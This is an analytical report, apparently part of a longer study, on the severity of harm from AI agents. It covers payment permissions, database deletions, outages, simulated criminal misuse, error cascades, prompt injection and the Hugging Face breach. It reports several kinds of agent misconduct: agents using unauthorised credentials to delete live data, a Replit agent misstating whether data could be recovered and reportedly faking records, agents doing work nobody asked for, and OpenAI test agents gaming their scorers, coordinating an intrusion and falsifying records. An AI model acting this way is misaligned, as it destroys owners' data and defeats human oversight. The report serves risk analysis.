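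In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The check reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. While it is on, the broadest permission rules users have written do not apply. The change therefore gives the agent more autonomy but narrows some of its permissions. In October the company announced it would extend the same default to most of its Claude apps. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

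Other coding tools work in a similar way. Cursor reports that about 7% of conversations in its coding tool's automated-review mode interrupt the user at least once. *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a 2026 review of five commercial agents, found that they tend to offer automated checks as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and that users can't always control those checks. Most of the agents let users change or withdraw permissions they had already granted.

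Companies that build their own agents seem to be more cautious. Stein cites a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues in which 68% restricted their agents, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened. Claude Code averaged about ten actions per instruction between October 2025 and April 2026, but sometimes took more than 100.

The figures show that developers and users of coding agents increasingly let the agents act without a person reviewing each step. Less human review does not necessarily lead to more severe harm, because an automated check may stop actions that a tired user would have approved.

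### Access to money

Access to money is the easiest kind to inspect, because payment systems define what an agent may do and within what limits. In early 2025, a shopping agent could usually find a product but not buy it. BGR's *AI Agents Like ChatGPT Will Soon Shop For You* reports that users of Operator, OpenAI's agent at the time, had to enter the payment details themselves.

Mastercard and Visa announced systems for agent payments that spring. Mastercard's Agent Pay lets users set purchase limits and allowed categories, and it may require a biometric check on the user's device for an unfamiliar or suspicious purchase. Visa said in its launch statement, reprinted in HapaKenya's *Visa Intelligent Commerce launched to support AI-driven shopping and payments* (2025), that "each consumer sets the limits" and the conditions under which the agent may buy. In both systems the agent receives a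 token in place of the card number, so a leak would expose less.

Other systems allow payments with less human involvement. Google introduced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025. It lets agents complete transactions even when the shopper isn't directly involved (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Cryptocurrency companies also enable such payments. According to Cointelegraph's *OpenAI launches AI payments in ChatGPT with Visa, Mastercard and Amex*, Coinbase's x402 protocol supports autonomous payments for digital services, and since May 2026 Circle has let agents hold and spend USDC, its dollar-linked digital currency, within predefined limits.

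OpenAI chose a stricter arrangement for ChatGPT Wallet, which it launched on 13 November 2026. The agent can complete a purchase only after the user sees the items, total cost and chosen card and approves the transaction with a face scan, fingerprint or similar check. The service was first available to adult Pro subscribers in the United States. OpenAI eventually wants users to be able to approve purchases in advance by setting a spending limit, product categories and a time period, but NDTV's *ChatGPT Can Now Shop And Pay For You* reports that the company says it needs further safeguards first.

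A Visa (2026) paper describes a similar progression and advises banks to improve assisted purchases now and prepare for autonomous ones. Visa has also published a specification that lets software agents pay by card from programs with no shopping page. Operators therefore seem to treat approval of every purchase as an early stage that may not last.

Two agents with the same spending limit can do different amounts of harm, because how they pay affects whether the money can be recovered. OpenAI says that wallet users keep the usual card protections in eligible disputes, for instance over faulty goods. Each approval also leaves a record of what the user allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet That Allows AI Agents To Pay For You* (2026). Mastercard is developing a tamper-resistant version of such a record with Google. These records can help a customer challenge a purchase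 that went beyond their instructions, but they are little help with a foolish purchase that stayed within them. Cryptocurrency payments are harder to reverse, which is one reason Stein singled them out.

The payment companies wrote most of this material to promote their own services. It describes the limits customers can set but not the amounts they choose, which could be $50 or $5,000. The type of limit also matters, because an agent limited to $100 per purchase, with no monthly limit, can spend $3,000 in 30 purchases. The launches show that agents have gained a new kind of access, but without data on the limits in use, they don't show how much money a typical agent can lose.

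### What a typical permission allows

The shift towards acting is well supported for coding agents by downloads, the mix of work and users' own settings. None of these measures how much harm a typical permission allows. Stein's method counts a file-editing tool once, whether its credential gives access to one folder or a company's entire server. Claude Code users' rules show which commands the agent may run, but the possible damage also depends on what those commands can reach from the user's machine.

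To measure whether agents are being given more consequential access, researchers would have to record which systems each agent's credentials open, how much it can spend and whether it can delete backups, across a fixed group of organisations. They would then have to repeat this a year later with the same organisations, since a new group might contain more cautious ones.

Until then, any estimate of how fast potential harm is growing depends on a stand-in, such as the value of Claude Code sessions. If harm per misbehaviour grew in proportion to the estimated value of the work, a 27% rise in six months would come to about 61% a year, or a growth factor *r* of 1.6 in Fogelson and colleagues' model. If the misbehaviour rate halved every year, expected harm per task would still fall. But nobody has shown that harm follows the value of the work, and a single credential with access to a live database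 could matter more than any change in the average.

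## What wrong actions have done through money, code and infrastructure

Permissions determine how much harm an agent could do, but evidence of the harm agents have done comes from incidents. The public usually learns of these when an angry owner posts an account or a supplier has to explain itself. Lost data is by far the best-documented kind of harm. Public accounts of agents losing money or causing outages are fewer and less detailed.

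### Deleted data

The commands to delete a test database and a live database may differ only in the name of the target. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test one can therefore delete it with a single valid command. Deletion takes seconds, so a person watching has little chance to step in.

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use to run their reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described losing data to a coding agent in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, posted on X on 25 April 2026. The previous afternoon, the commercial coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had been doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a *volume* (a storage disk) at Railway, the company that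 hosts PocketOS's systems, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that authorises requests to Railway. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he didn't know it also authorised deletions. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's system deleted the live database without asking for confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds.

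The volume's backups disappeared at the same time, and the newest backup Crane could still use was three months old. When people arrived to collect their cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

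*'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced the data's recovery on Sunday. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team had restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. The harm was therefore about two days of disruption for PocketOS and its customers, plus a lot of manual work. Nobody has published an estimate of the cost.

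### What Crane and Railway dispute

Crane wrote that Railway had no way to restrict a token, so every token had full control. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replied that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. He wrote that Crane's token covered the whole account because the process for creating it didn't make the choice obvious.

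Both may be largely right. The limits Abdelwahab lists for these tokens restrict where a token works, whereas Crane wanted to restrict what it can do, for instance by letting it change domains but not delete storage. A token for the staging environment alone would probably have prevented the loss. But Crane's token was for managing domains, and a token that covers the live environment might still have allowed the deletion.

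They also disagree about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway stored them on the same volume as the data, and quoted its documentation, which warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, and that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of hardware failures or natural disasters. Railway now delays deleting backups as well, which suggests that the agent's request did more than hide them.

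Cooper counts the 30 minutes for the repair from when he and Crane connected. Crane says he had alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion. His post quotes a reply from Cooper but later, inconsistently, complains that Cooper had not responded in public. The delay in reaching the right person mattered far more to the rental firms than the speed of the repair.

Before the incident, a careful owner would have had good reason to assume that such a deletion was permanent. Eleven days earlier, another customer had lost a volume through the same kind of request, with no sign that an AI agent was involved. In Railway's support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee replied that these deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made through Railway's website. PocketOS got its data back through Railway, which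 suggests that "permanent" described what the company promised customers, not the limit of what its engineers could retrieve. The millions of views on Crane's post may also have helped.

According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), the company then changed its system so that deletions through its programming interface also become permanent only after 48 hours. The same mistaken request today would still take the database offline, but Crane, who noticed the loss within minutes, could undo it himself.

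ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* quotes security executives who blame access control more than the model. Their companies sell security products, but the distinction is useful. The agent misbehaved by using a token that nobody had given it for the task, and a better model might do this less often. The amount of harm depended on the token's scope, the location of the backups and the lack of a delay before deletion. The same request from a faulty script would have done as much damage.

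### Other deletions

An agent that has caused harm can make it worse by giving its owner wrong information about what can be repaired. In July 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur, although he had told it to make no changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told him Replit's rollback function would not work. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data. Fortune describes the recovery as manual, but LatestLY reproduces a post in which Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". If he had believed the agent, he might have lost recoverable data.

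It is unclear why the agent gave the wrong answer. Lemkin thought it had either made the answer up or didn't know what recovery options existed. Trout and colleagues go further in their insurance report, writing that the agent faked about 4,000 records to cover up the deletion. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable, according to The Stack, and the company began automatically separating its customers' test databases from their live ones.

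A newer model made a similar mistake a year later. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) relays a developer's Reddit post about Claude Opus 5. The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands by itself. The agent used a tool that compares versions of a database by emptying a scratch database and rebuilding one version in it. It named the live database as the scratch one, and the tool reset all 22 tables. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and other sources, but part of the site needed rebuilding.

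In September 2026 another developer reported losing 48,218 files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes how Claude Code, while updating a copy of the project, wrote its own clean-up script. The script protected folders that were linked to the live project but not the folders nested inside them. The files could not be recovered because the script also damaged the project's version history and the developer had no copy elsewhere.

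In both cases the agent stopped and reported the damage, although Abdelwahab argues that agents tend to carry on after a mistake, where a person would stop and ask for help. The quick reports helped only the developer who had backups.

Both stories are weakly sourced, since each rests on one person's Reddit post, and the author of the September post has since deleted it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a potentially more expensive loss in October, which calls for the same caution. It reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped months of editing work.

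### Money

An agent can lose money by putting a wrong amount, recipient or price into a valid transaction. If it enters $50,000 instead of $50, the payment system will process the payment if the limit allows it. After a mistaken purchase in a market, the loss can grow because the price can keep falling until someone notices and sells, and a large enough sale pushes the price down further.

In August 2012 a faulty program at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market, and the firm lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. The program was ordinary software rather than an AI agent, but it was authorised to trade for the firm, and nobody stopped it in time. The case shows how much an automated system with trading access can lose in less than an hour, but not how often an AI agent would make such an error.

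The best-documented loss by an AI agent running a business is far smaller. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. It handed out discounts and sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. The shop had little to lose, and no single action was disastrous, but its net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800 in about a month, according to Anthropic's own report.

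This experiment had a small budget, so it can't show what happens when a company gives an agent a large one. Stein counted far more payment tools in 2026 than in 2025, but no large loss from an agent's mistaken payment is as well documented as the PocketOS deletion. Companies may be setting low payment limits or approving large payments by hand. They may also not be disclosing their losses, which is easier when no customers notice.

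Lost data can also cause billing problems. When Crane restored his three-month-old backup, PocketOS's newest customers were missing from it, but the payment service kept billing them. He expected the mismatch to take weeks to sort out.

A mistaken payment differs from a deletion because someone else ends up with the money. The owner may lose all of it, but the loss to society is much smaller. However good the owner's records are, getting the money back depends on the recipient or a bank. Adding the dollar losses from mistaken payments to those from destroyed data therefore combines two kinds of harm.

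### Infrastructure

A wrong change to shared infrastructure harms everyone who depends on it. The cost of an outage is roughly the number of customers affected, times what each loses per hour, times the number of hours. Suppose an agent's wrong setting takes down a service that 2,000 businesses use, and each loses $100 an hour. The outage costs $200,000 an hour, or $2.6 million if it lasts 13 hours. The same error on a service with two such customers would cost $200 an hour.

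An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, lasted about 13 hours in December 2025. RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a short Russian news item, attributes it to an internal AI agent that disabled part of a working environment. Amazon disputes that AI was to blame. It publicly attributed the outage to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said it affected only one service in one region.

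The disagreement is about blame. If Amazon is right that the access controls were wrong, the incident is still an example of excessive permissions, because a person had set up the access that made the action possible. The severity is harder to judge because there is no public figure for the loss, which may have been small if only a few customers needed the service during the thirteen-hour outage.

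An agent can also contribute to harm without any access of its own. ITPro reported in March 2026 that an engineer at Meta followed an agent's advice and exposed users' data to employees who should not have seen it. The engineer had the permission and carried out the action, so restricting what the agent could do would not have prevented the leak. The engineer was supposed to check the agent's advice but trusted it.

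### Simulated harm

Real incidents are too few and too varied to show how severe harm could become, so some researchers use simulations. In *ANCHOR*, Song and Qi (2026) tested eight AI models as command-line agents, which work by typing commands to a computer. They wrote tasks that a criminal might give such an agent, based on US court opinions in criminal cases. In the simplest test, they gave the agents 300 of these tasks directly. In the hardest, they used 30 tasks, and an AI model played a malicious user who kept trying after a refusal. Another model simulated the email, cloud and other services, so the agents could not hurt anyone.

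Another AI model then rated each run from 0 to 100 by how much harm the agent's work could enable. Song and Qi interpret scores of 40 to 55 as projected losses of hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, and scores above 70 as a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar harm. Every model gave in to the persistent user. For the three closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash), 78–83% of runs scored above 70.

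Each model was tested on 30 tasks, so that share is about 24 runs per model. By a standard calculation, this is consistent with a true share of about 63% to 90%.

The more important limitation is that the ratings measure potential harm rather than actual losses. A fraudster trying to steal a billion dollars could be stopped by victims who don't respond, banks that freeze the accounts or police who notice, but the simulation included none of these obstacles. The test also measures deliberate misuse, in which the user pushes the agent towards a harmful result. Nobody pushes an agent's mistakes towards the worst outcome, so the scores don't measure the average severity of mistakes.

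The ratings also depend on how the researchers set up the test. When they gave Claude Haiku 4.5 realistic office files and simulated company systems, its average score for the scale of harm rose from 65.7 to 83.7, while its score for helping with the task fell from 98.6 to 88.2. The AI judges also made mistakes. They classified two GPT-5.2 runs as refusals, but the researchers read them and found that the agent had done everything the user wanted and described it in safety-oriented language.

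Song and Qi's results are more useful for comparing models because they include both how often each model complied and how harmful the result was. The table covers the direct requests to the open models, which anyone can download. The severity score is the average of the two scores just described, and the last column multiplies that score by the share of tasks on which the models complied.

| Models | Share refused | Severity score when they complied | Score per task, counting refusals as zero |
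|---|---|---|---|
| Two smaller models (8 and 14 billion parameters) | 16–39% | 38–44 | about 23–37 |
| Three larger models (roughly 200–300 billion parameters) | 55–72% | 51–58 | about 14–26 |

The larger models complied less often but did worse things when they complied, a pattern Anthropic described with its mountain guide analogy. In this test, the lower rate outweighed the higher severity, so the larger models were safer overall.

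That result depends on treating the scores as amounts of harm, but they may only be rankings, like the risk scores for whole agents. If every ten points meant ten times as much harm, the larger models' extra 13 or so points would mean about 20 times as much harm per run. The larger models would then be roughly ten times worse than the smaller ones, even though they complied about half as often, so the same data can support either conclusion.

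Claude Haiku 4.5 refused every direct request. Against the persistent user, it took about 20 exchanges on average to finish a task, compared with four or five for the open models, but its final score was the second highest of the eight models. That score probably overstates the danger in practice, because a user who has to push for 20 exchanges is easier to detect and more likely to give up.

The agents also often did more than the user requested. In one run the user asked for a secure way to transfer money, and the agent built a cryptocurrency payment system instead of using an existing service. Depending on the model, 9% to 51% of runs went well beyond the task by Song and Qi's threshold. An agent that does unrequested work can also make honest mistakes that cause harm its owner had no reason to expect. The PocketOS agent was doing unrequested work when it deleted the database.

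### Has recorded severity risen?

Trout and colleagues cite a sequence of cases to support their claim that the worst losses are growing. In 2022, an Air Canada customer service chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. In 2025, Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google over false statements in its AI search results, which the solar company blames for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. For 2026, Trout and colleagues point to lawsuits over unauthorised legal advice and wrongful deaths, and they expect that each wrongful-death suit could settle for millions or tens of millions.

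The apparent steep rise from a single passenger's refund to deaths may reflect which cases Trout and colleagues chose. They picked a few from a large number and don't explain how. They also report that US consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits in 2025, 140% more than in 2024, so the largest claim may have grown simply because there were more claims.

The later amounts are also claims or forecasts rather than losses that a court has confirmed. Wolf River Electric would have to show that the false statements made it lose the contracts. Trout and colleagues expect large settlements over the deaths partly because the defendants are rich and the victims were young. The size of a settlement therefore depends partly on who is paying, and people will claim more from Google than from a small company that made the same mistake.

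The other cases, like the wrongful-death suits, concern text that people read or believed, not actions by an agent, so the sequence is not evidence that wider access to payments, code or infrastructure has made failures worse. The lead author also works for a company that insures AI agents, and that company benefits if businesses believe the risk is large but insurable.

The agent incidents do not show a rising trend in harm either. Lemkin recovered his data in July 2025, and PocketOS recovered apparently everything in April 2026, after two days of disruption. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, a newer and stronger model than the one at PocketOS, deleted a personal website. It did far less harm because the website mattered less. The two reports of permanent losses, from September and October 2026, are the most recent but also among the least verified. How serious each case was depended mostly on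 how valuable the data was and whether a usable backup existed.

According to RIAMO, a broader count by Cyera, which sells data security products, covered 7,246 public reports of incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. Of these, 344 concerned companies. Cyera confirmed real damage in 137 of the 344, and 65 of the 137 involved deleted data. The agents almost always had access to a command line or a code repository, and they did not ask for confirmation before running dangerous commands.

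This supports the impression that deletion is the most common serious accident, but it shows little about severity because the count doesn't include the cost of each case. It also gives one total for the whole period, so it can't show a trend. The result depends on what counts as damage. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* gives a headline figure of 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved, more than the 137 with confirmed damage.

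News reports can also misstate an incident's severity, because the first ones usually come out before anyone knows what can be recovered. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months, and RIAMO's later summary mentions the deletion of the database and its backups but not their recovery. An analyst who relied on either report would record the loss of three months of data. A collection of such reports would tend to overstate lasting losses. It would also leave out incidents that companies repaired quietly, which are probably milder on average, so the typical incident would look worse than it is.

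Insurance claims would be better evidence, because a claim states an amount and the insurer has a reason to check it. Trout and colleagues recommend a shared database combining claims with public reports. They estimate that over 90% of insurers' current exposure to AI agents comes from older policies that don't mention AI. An insurer that pays for a deleted database under an ordinary cyber policy may have no record that an agent deleted it.

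## Harm through other agents, shared models and attackers

In the PocketOS deletion, one agent made one mistake, and the harm was limited to one company and its customers. Such cases are easy to add up, because a deletion at one company doesn't make a deletion at another more likely. But people also connect agents to one another, run large numbers of them on the same few models and expose them to attackers. One failure can then set off others, many agents can fail at once, and attackers can cause failures where they do the most damage.

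### Errors that spread between agents

An agent that can instruct other agents can pass its mistakes on to them. If a coordinating agent tells ten others to empty the wrong folder, each on a different customer's server, its one mistake affects ten customers.

Let *b* be the average number of further failures that each failure causes. A first failure causes *b* more on average, those cause *b*² more, and so on. As long as *b* is below 1, the average number of failures in a cascade, counting the first, is

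1 + b + b² + b³ + … = 1/(1 − b)

The table also gives the median cascade size. At least half of all cascades are this size or smaller. The median is calculated by assuming that each failure triggers others at random and independently (a Poisson distribution).

| Further failures per failure (*b*) | Average cascade | Median cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 |

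Most cascades die out almost at once but a few become very long, so the average can grow a lot while the typical case looks the same. If *b* rose from 0.9 to 0.99 in an organisation's network of agents, expected harm would grow tenfold, but staff who looked at a typical incident would notice no difference.

At *b* = 1 the average cascade size is infinite, although every cascade eventually stops. The distribution of sizes is heavy-tailed, so reaching a hundred times the size is only about ten times less likely. Above 1, some cascades continue until they run out of agents to affect or someone intervenes, as about 18% would at *b* = 1.1. If each agent can fail only once, a group of 50 agents can't produce more than 50 failures, so the formula overstates the average for small groups when *b* is close to 1.

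The value of *b* depends on how people connect the agents as well as on the model. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how an error spreads through a group of collaborating AI agents. In each round, an agent picks up an error from each agent it listens to at a rate β, and agents correct a share δ of the existing errors. An error that starts small grows if

β × ρ > δ

where ρ measures how densely the agents are connected (mathematically, it is the spectral radius of the matrix of links). If every agent reads the output of five others, ρ is 5. Suppose that β is 4% and δ is 25%. With five links per agent, β × ρ is 20% and the error dies out. With ten links it is 40% and the error spreads, although no agent has become worse at spotting mistakes.

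A coordinator can greatly increase ρ. If 100 agents each exchange messages only with one coordinator, the average agent has about two links, but ρ is 10. *From Spark to Fire* compares its model with errors spreading among real language models. Errors quickly reached most of the group when it was highly connected or relied on a hub, and built up more slowly when communication was decentralised. The inequality describes only the early stage of spread, and an error in a shared text is not yet a harmful action. These results therefore show how *b* can grow, but not its value for agents that delete files or send payments.

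A second agent can also correct the first one's mistake, which lowers *b*. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) tests both possibilities by inserting false claims into chains of up to seven agents and recording whether the later agents correct, preserve, weaken or amplify them.

A group of agents can correct an error only if its members judge for themselves. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) studies groups in which each model's decision becomes an input for the others. It argues that a cascade may fail to correct itself if the agents' influence on each other is strong relative to their independent judgement. Nagaraj and Lee add that agents might defer to each other more under stress and so fail together, even if they run on different models.

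Agents also exchange ordinary language, so a compromised agent can persuade others as well as send them faulty data. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, *b* is the sum of a technical part and a persuasion part. If the technical part is 0.6 and the persuasion part is 0.5, cutting the technical connections lowers *b* from 1.1 to 0.5 and stops the spread. If the persuasion part were 1.2, the error would keep spreading even if engineers cut every technical connection.

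### Many agents on one model

Agents that run on the same model can fail together even if they never interact. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments. Stein warns that a flaw in a widely used model affects every agent built on it, and that a single bad update could cause simultaneous failures across financial systems or critical infrastructure.

Sharing a model does not by itself change the expected harm. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year. The expected number of failures is ten, whether or not the agents share a model. If they fail independently, more than 99% of years have between 3 and 20 failures. If they always fail together, on average 99 years in 100 have no failures and one has 1,000. An owner could watch these agents for decades without seeing a failure.

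Real agents on one model fall somewhere between these extremes. Nagaraj and Lee simulated such a case to find how much money an owner would need per agent to cover the losses that people could in principle recover, in all but the worst 1% of cases. The owner of a single agent needed $2,245. With 256 independent agents, the figure was $153 per agent, because an unusually bad result for one agent was averaged with ordinary results for the others. With 256 agents sharing one model, it was $782 per agent, about five times as much as for independent agents.

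Nagaraj and Lee's figures show that running a fleet on one model removes some of the benefit of diversification, but they don't support the paper's conclusion that essentially none remains. Each agent in the fleet needs $782, which is 65% less than the $2,245 it would need alone or if all the agents always failed together. The simulation assumes only a partial link between the agents, with a correlation of 0.55 in the hidden variable that decides which ones an attack hits.

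Nagaraj and Lee invented the 0.55 and every other parameter in the simulation, and they describe estimating such values from real deployments as an unsolved problem. If agents on one model fail together less often than Nagaraj and Lee assumed, the gap between $153 and $782 would be smaller.

Their simulation also shows why testing one agent at a time would miss this problem. Raising the correlation from 0.55 to 0.80 broke none of their limits on harm in a single episode, because the correlation affects only how often many agents fail at once.

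Trout and colleagues consider losses caused by failures at AI model providers uninsurable for now, so they recommend that insurers exclude them. If insurers do so, a business whose agents fail as part of a mass failure will bear the loss itself. According to Stein, the broader dangers of many agents acting alike, such as simultaneous withdrawals that cause a bank run, are mostly theoretical so far.

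### When an attacker controls the agent

An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads, a technique called *prompt injection*. The agent may follow these instructions as if they came from its user. Stein reports that criminals have manipulated agents into leaking sensitive information and transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Attackers look for the place where a wrong action would benefit them most, whereas ordinary mistakes can happen anywhere. An attack makes harmful actions more likely, extends the agent's reach by using permissions it rarely needs, and can hide the evidence until it is too late to undo the damage. Because an attack can raise rate, severity and reach together, multiplying their separate averages underestimates expected harm. Bankers face a similar problem, called *wrong-way risk*, when a borrower tends to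 owe the most at the time it is least able to pay.

Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 episodes in which an agent handling customer accounts took 12 steps that could cause harm. An attack occurred in 3% of episodes and changed settings for financial harm.

| Setting | Normal episode | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a step is harmful | 0.4% | 18% |
| Share of the harm that someone prevents or repairs | 85% | 25% |
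| Reach, relative to normal | 1 | 2.5 |
| Chance of an irreversible transfer (median $80,000) | 0.5% | 10% |

Multiplying the separate averages gave an expected loss of $838 per episode, but the average loss in the simulation was $1,775, more than twice as much. One episode in a thousand lost at least $373,084, about 210 times the simulation's average. Attacks made up 98% of the worst 1% of episodes.

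The settings explain most of this result. Leaving aside the irreversible transfers, an attack makes a harmful step 45 times as likely, increases the unrepaired share of the harm fivefold and multiplies reach by 2.5, so the expected loss per step is about 560 times as high. Attacks in 3% of episodes would then cause about 95% of the expected loss outside those transfers. Attacks in 0.3% of episodes would still cause about 63% of it.

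Nagaraj and Lee chose the 3% figure and assumed that an attack worsens every factor at once. The simulation shows how wrong an estimate based on separate averages can be if real attacks do this, but not whether they do, and its dollar amounts are not forecasts. An attack that raised the chance of a harmful step without affecting reach or repair would not cause this error.

An attack can be harmful without being extreme in any one respect. When Nagaraj and Lee made every setting moderately worse at the same time, the harm reached 1.5 to 2.3 times each limit they had set. A company that tests its agents against one threat at a time could miss such an attack.

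Human review may also become less effective during an attack. In the simulation, reviewers can check only a limited number of actions, and they block 90% of the harmful ones they check. Suppose a reviewer can check 100 actions a day. If 100 harmful actions need checking in one day, 10 get through. If an attack produces 1,000, the reviewer still blocks 90, and 910 get through.

Nagaraj and Lee argue that a large fleet of agents on one model can also attract attacks that would not be worth the effort against a single agent. If one trick works on every agent in the fleet, the attacker's potential gain grows with the number of agents, while the effort needed to find the trick stays the same.

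### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

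The most detailed account of their behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. About 1,200 of them found ways to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat the program that scored them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked.

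The attack spread between agents. After one agent made a first breach and another confirmed it on the message board, hundreds stopped what they were doing and joined in. One coordinating agent also sent out hundreds of assignments, and agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to the coordinator, which is consistent with a true share of about 17% to 48%.

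However, the board's growth can't be used to work out *b*, because some of it came from additional agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July.

A shared model may explain part of the spread. METR attributes about 95% of the activity to a single internal research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's technical report says the agents running on the research model were trained while other agents were using an earlier message board, so they may have had similar habits before they exchanged any messages. Because almost all of the agents ran on one model, it isn't possible to tell from the records how much of the joint behaviour came from that model rather than from the messages.

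According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 workers (units that process data) in Hugging Face's live dataset service. They downloaded four private code repositories, obtained credentials and some internal data, and gained administrator-level control of one cluster of machines. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data or its products. OpenAI describes access and copying rather than destruction, so the agents could probably have done much more harm than they did. But nobody can take back copied data, and the harm it eventually causes depends on who holds it.

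OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, after Hugging Face had cut off the agents on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity during another ExploitGym run, but staff on duty advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had compromised an internal system, took the system offline and resumed cybersecurity tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

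METR lists several limits to its evidence. OpenAI supplied the records, chose the period to investigate and could remove confidential information from the published report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long to read in full, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, to analyse them. The model made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the records, although METR found only small tests of falsification.

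METR's work did not cover the extent of the damage, so the account of what the agents reached is OpenAI's own. The incident is also weak evidence of how often agents in ordinary use would do something similar. The research model was not intended for release, and OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. METR did not assess those safeguards in general, but thinks the ones OpenAI had switched off would probably have blocked many of the actions.

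### Whether caution makes severe failures rarer

Attacks make severe failures more common than an average failure rate implies, while caution makes them less common. A model may check carefully before it deletes a database but not before it renames a file. A user who approves routine requests without reading them may stop to read one for a large payment.

Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 10,000 are dangerous and would each cost $100,000 if they went wrong. If it misbehaves in 1 in 1,000 actions of every kind, the owner should expect ten dangerous failures, costing $1 million. If it misbehaves a tenth as often in dangerous actions as in others, the owner should expect one, costing $100,000. The total number of misbehaviours falls from 1,000 to 991, so the difference would be hard to see in the overall rate.

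Some evidence suggests that models and people do take more care. In Song and Qi's tests, the larger open models refused more than half of direct requests to carry out criminal tasks. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* adjusted their supervision to a task's risk. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed AI adoption because they feared errors. This caution reduces exposure, although the survey doesn't show that leaders held back most where the danger was greatest.

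Even in the Hugging Face attack, the agents may have shown some restraint. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's technical report, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He said it was exploring what it could do and behaving somewhat cautiously. At least one agent declined to take part after judging the activity malicious.

Of the 533 agents in METR's records that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the other agents. If caution reliably increased with the stakes, more of them should have refused. These agents were not typical, though, because they had already been on a board used mainly to share ways of cheating. The roughly 1,200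 agents on the board were at most about 6% of those OpenAI launched. Many of the others may never have found the board, so their absence doesn't show that they would have refused.

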